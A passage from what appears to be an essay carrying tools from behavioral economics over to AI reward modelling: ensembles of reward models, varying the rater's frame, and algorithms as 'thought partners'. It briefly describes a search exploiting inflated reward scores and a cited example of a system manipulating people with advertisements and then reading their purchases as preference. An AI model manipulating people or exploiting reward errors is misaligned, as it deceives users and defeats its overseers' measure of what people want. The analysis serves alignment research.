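The most useful habit developers could borrow is to state which choices they count and check what changes when they count others. A developer could train several reward models, each leaving out a different set of doubtful labels, and let the system act on its own only where all the models agree. This would be a rough version of P*, the unambiguous choice relation, and like P* it might often give no answer. When it gives none, an assistant can ask the person it is helping, which a tax authority cannot do.

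Developers could also deliberately vary the frame by showing the same rater the same answers in a different order or with different wording. And they could look for evidence, independent of the rating itself, that the rater misunderstood. If she rated a long answer after four seconds, or changed her mind on seeing a factual error she had missed, there is reason to discount her first rating.

Other tools from economics transfer badly to AI systems. Economists argue that choices can be trusted because people know their own aims and live with the results, but someone paid to rate a stranger's conversation doesn't know the stranger's aims or live with the results. The light-bulb experiment could measure a bias in dollars because people were spending money, whereas raters aren't spending money and a reward score has no natural unit.

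The tax formulas also only need to be accurate for people close to indifference. An AI system, by contrast, searches for the answer that the reward model scores highest. If a thousand answers are equally good and each score is slightly wrong, the search will find the answer whose score is most inflated. A bias that barely matters for an average answer can therefore determine which answer people see.

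The hardest difference to handle is that an AI system can create the frame. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they love the product. P* doesn't help here because it can't rank frames, and choosing a frame, by deciding what to show first, is most of what a recommendation algorithm does.

Some economists would use that influence openly. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, observe that leaving people alone does little about their mistakes, while nudging them plays down their differences. They propose algorithms as "thought partners" that help each person approach reflective equilibrium, roughly the point where someone's choices and principles fit together after they have considered both. Joe could talk over the cake and the fruit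 instead of having a system guess which he prefers. His answer might still depend on whether the system mentioned his arteries or his enjoyment first. A developer could test for that by starting the conversation both ways and checking whether people like Joe make the same choice.
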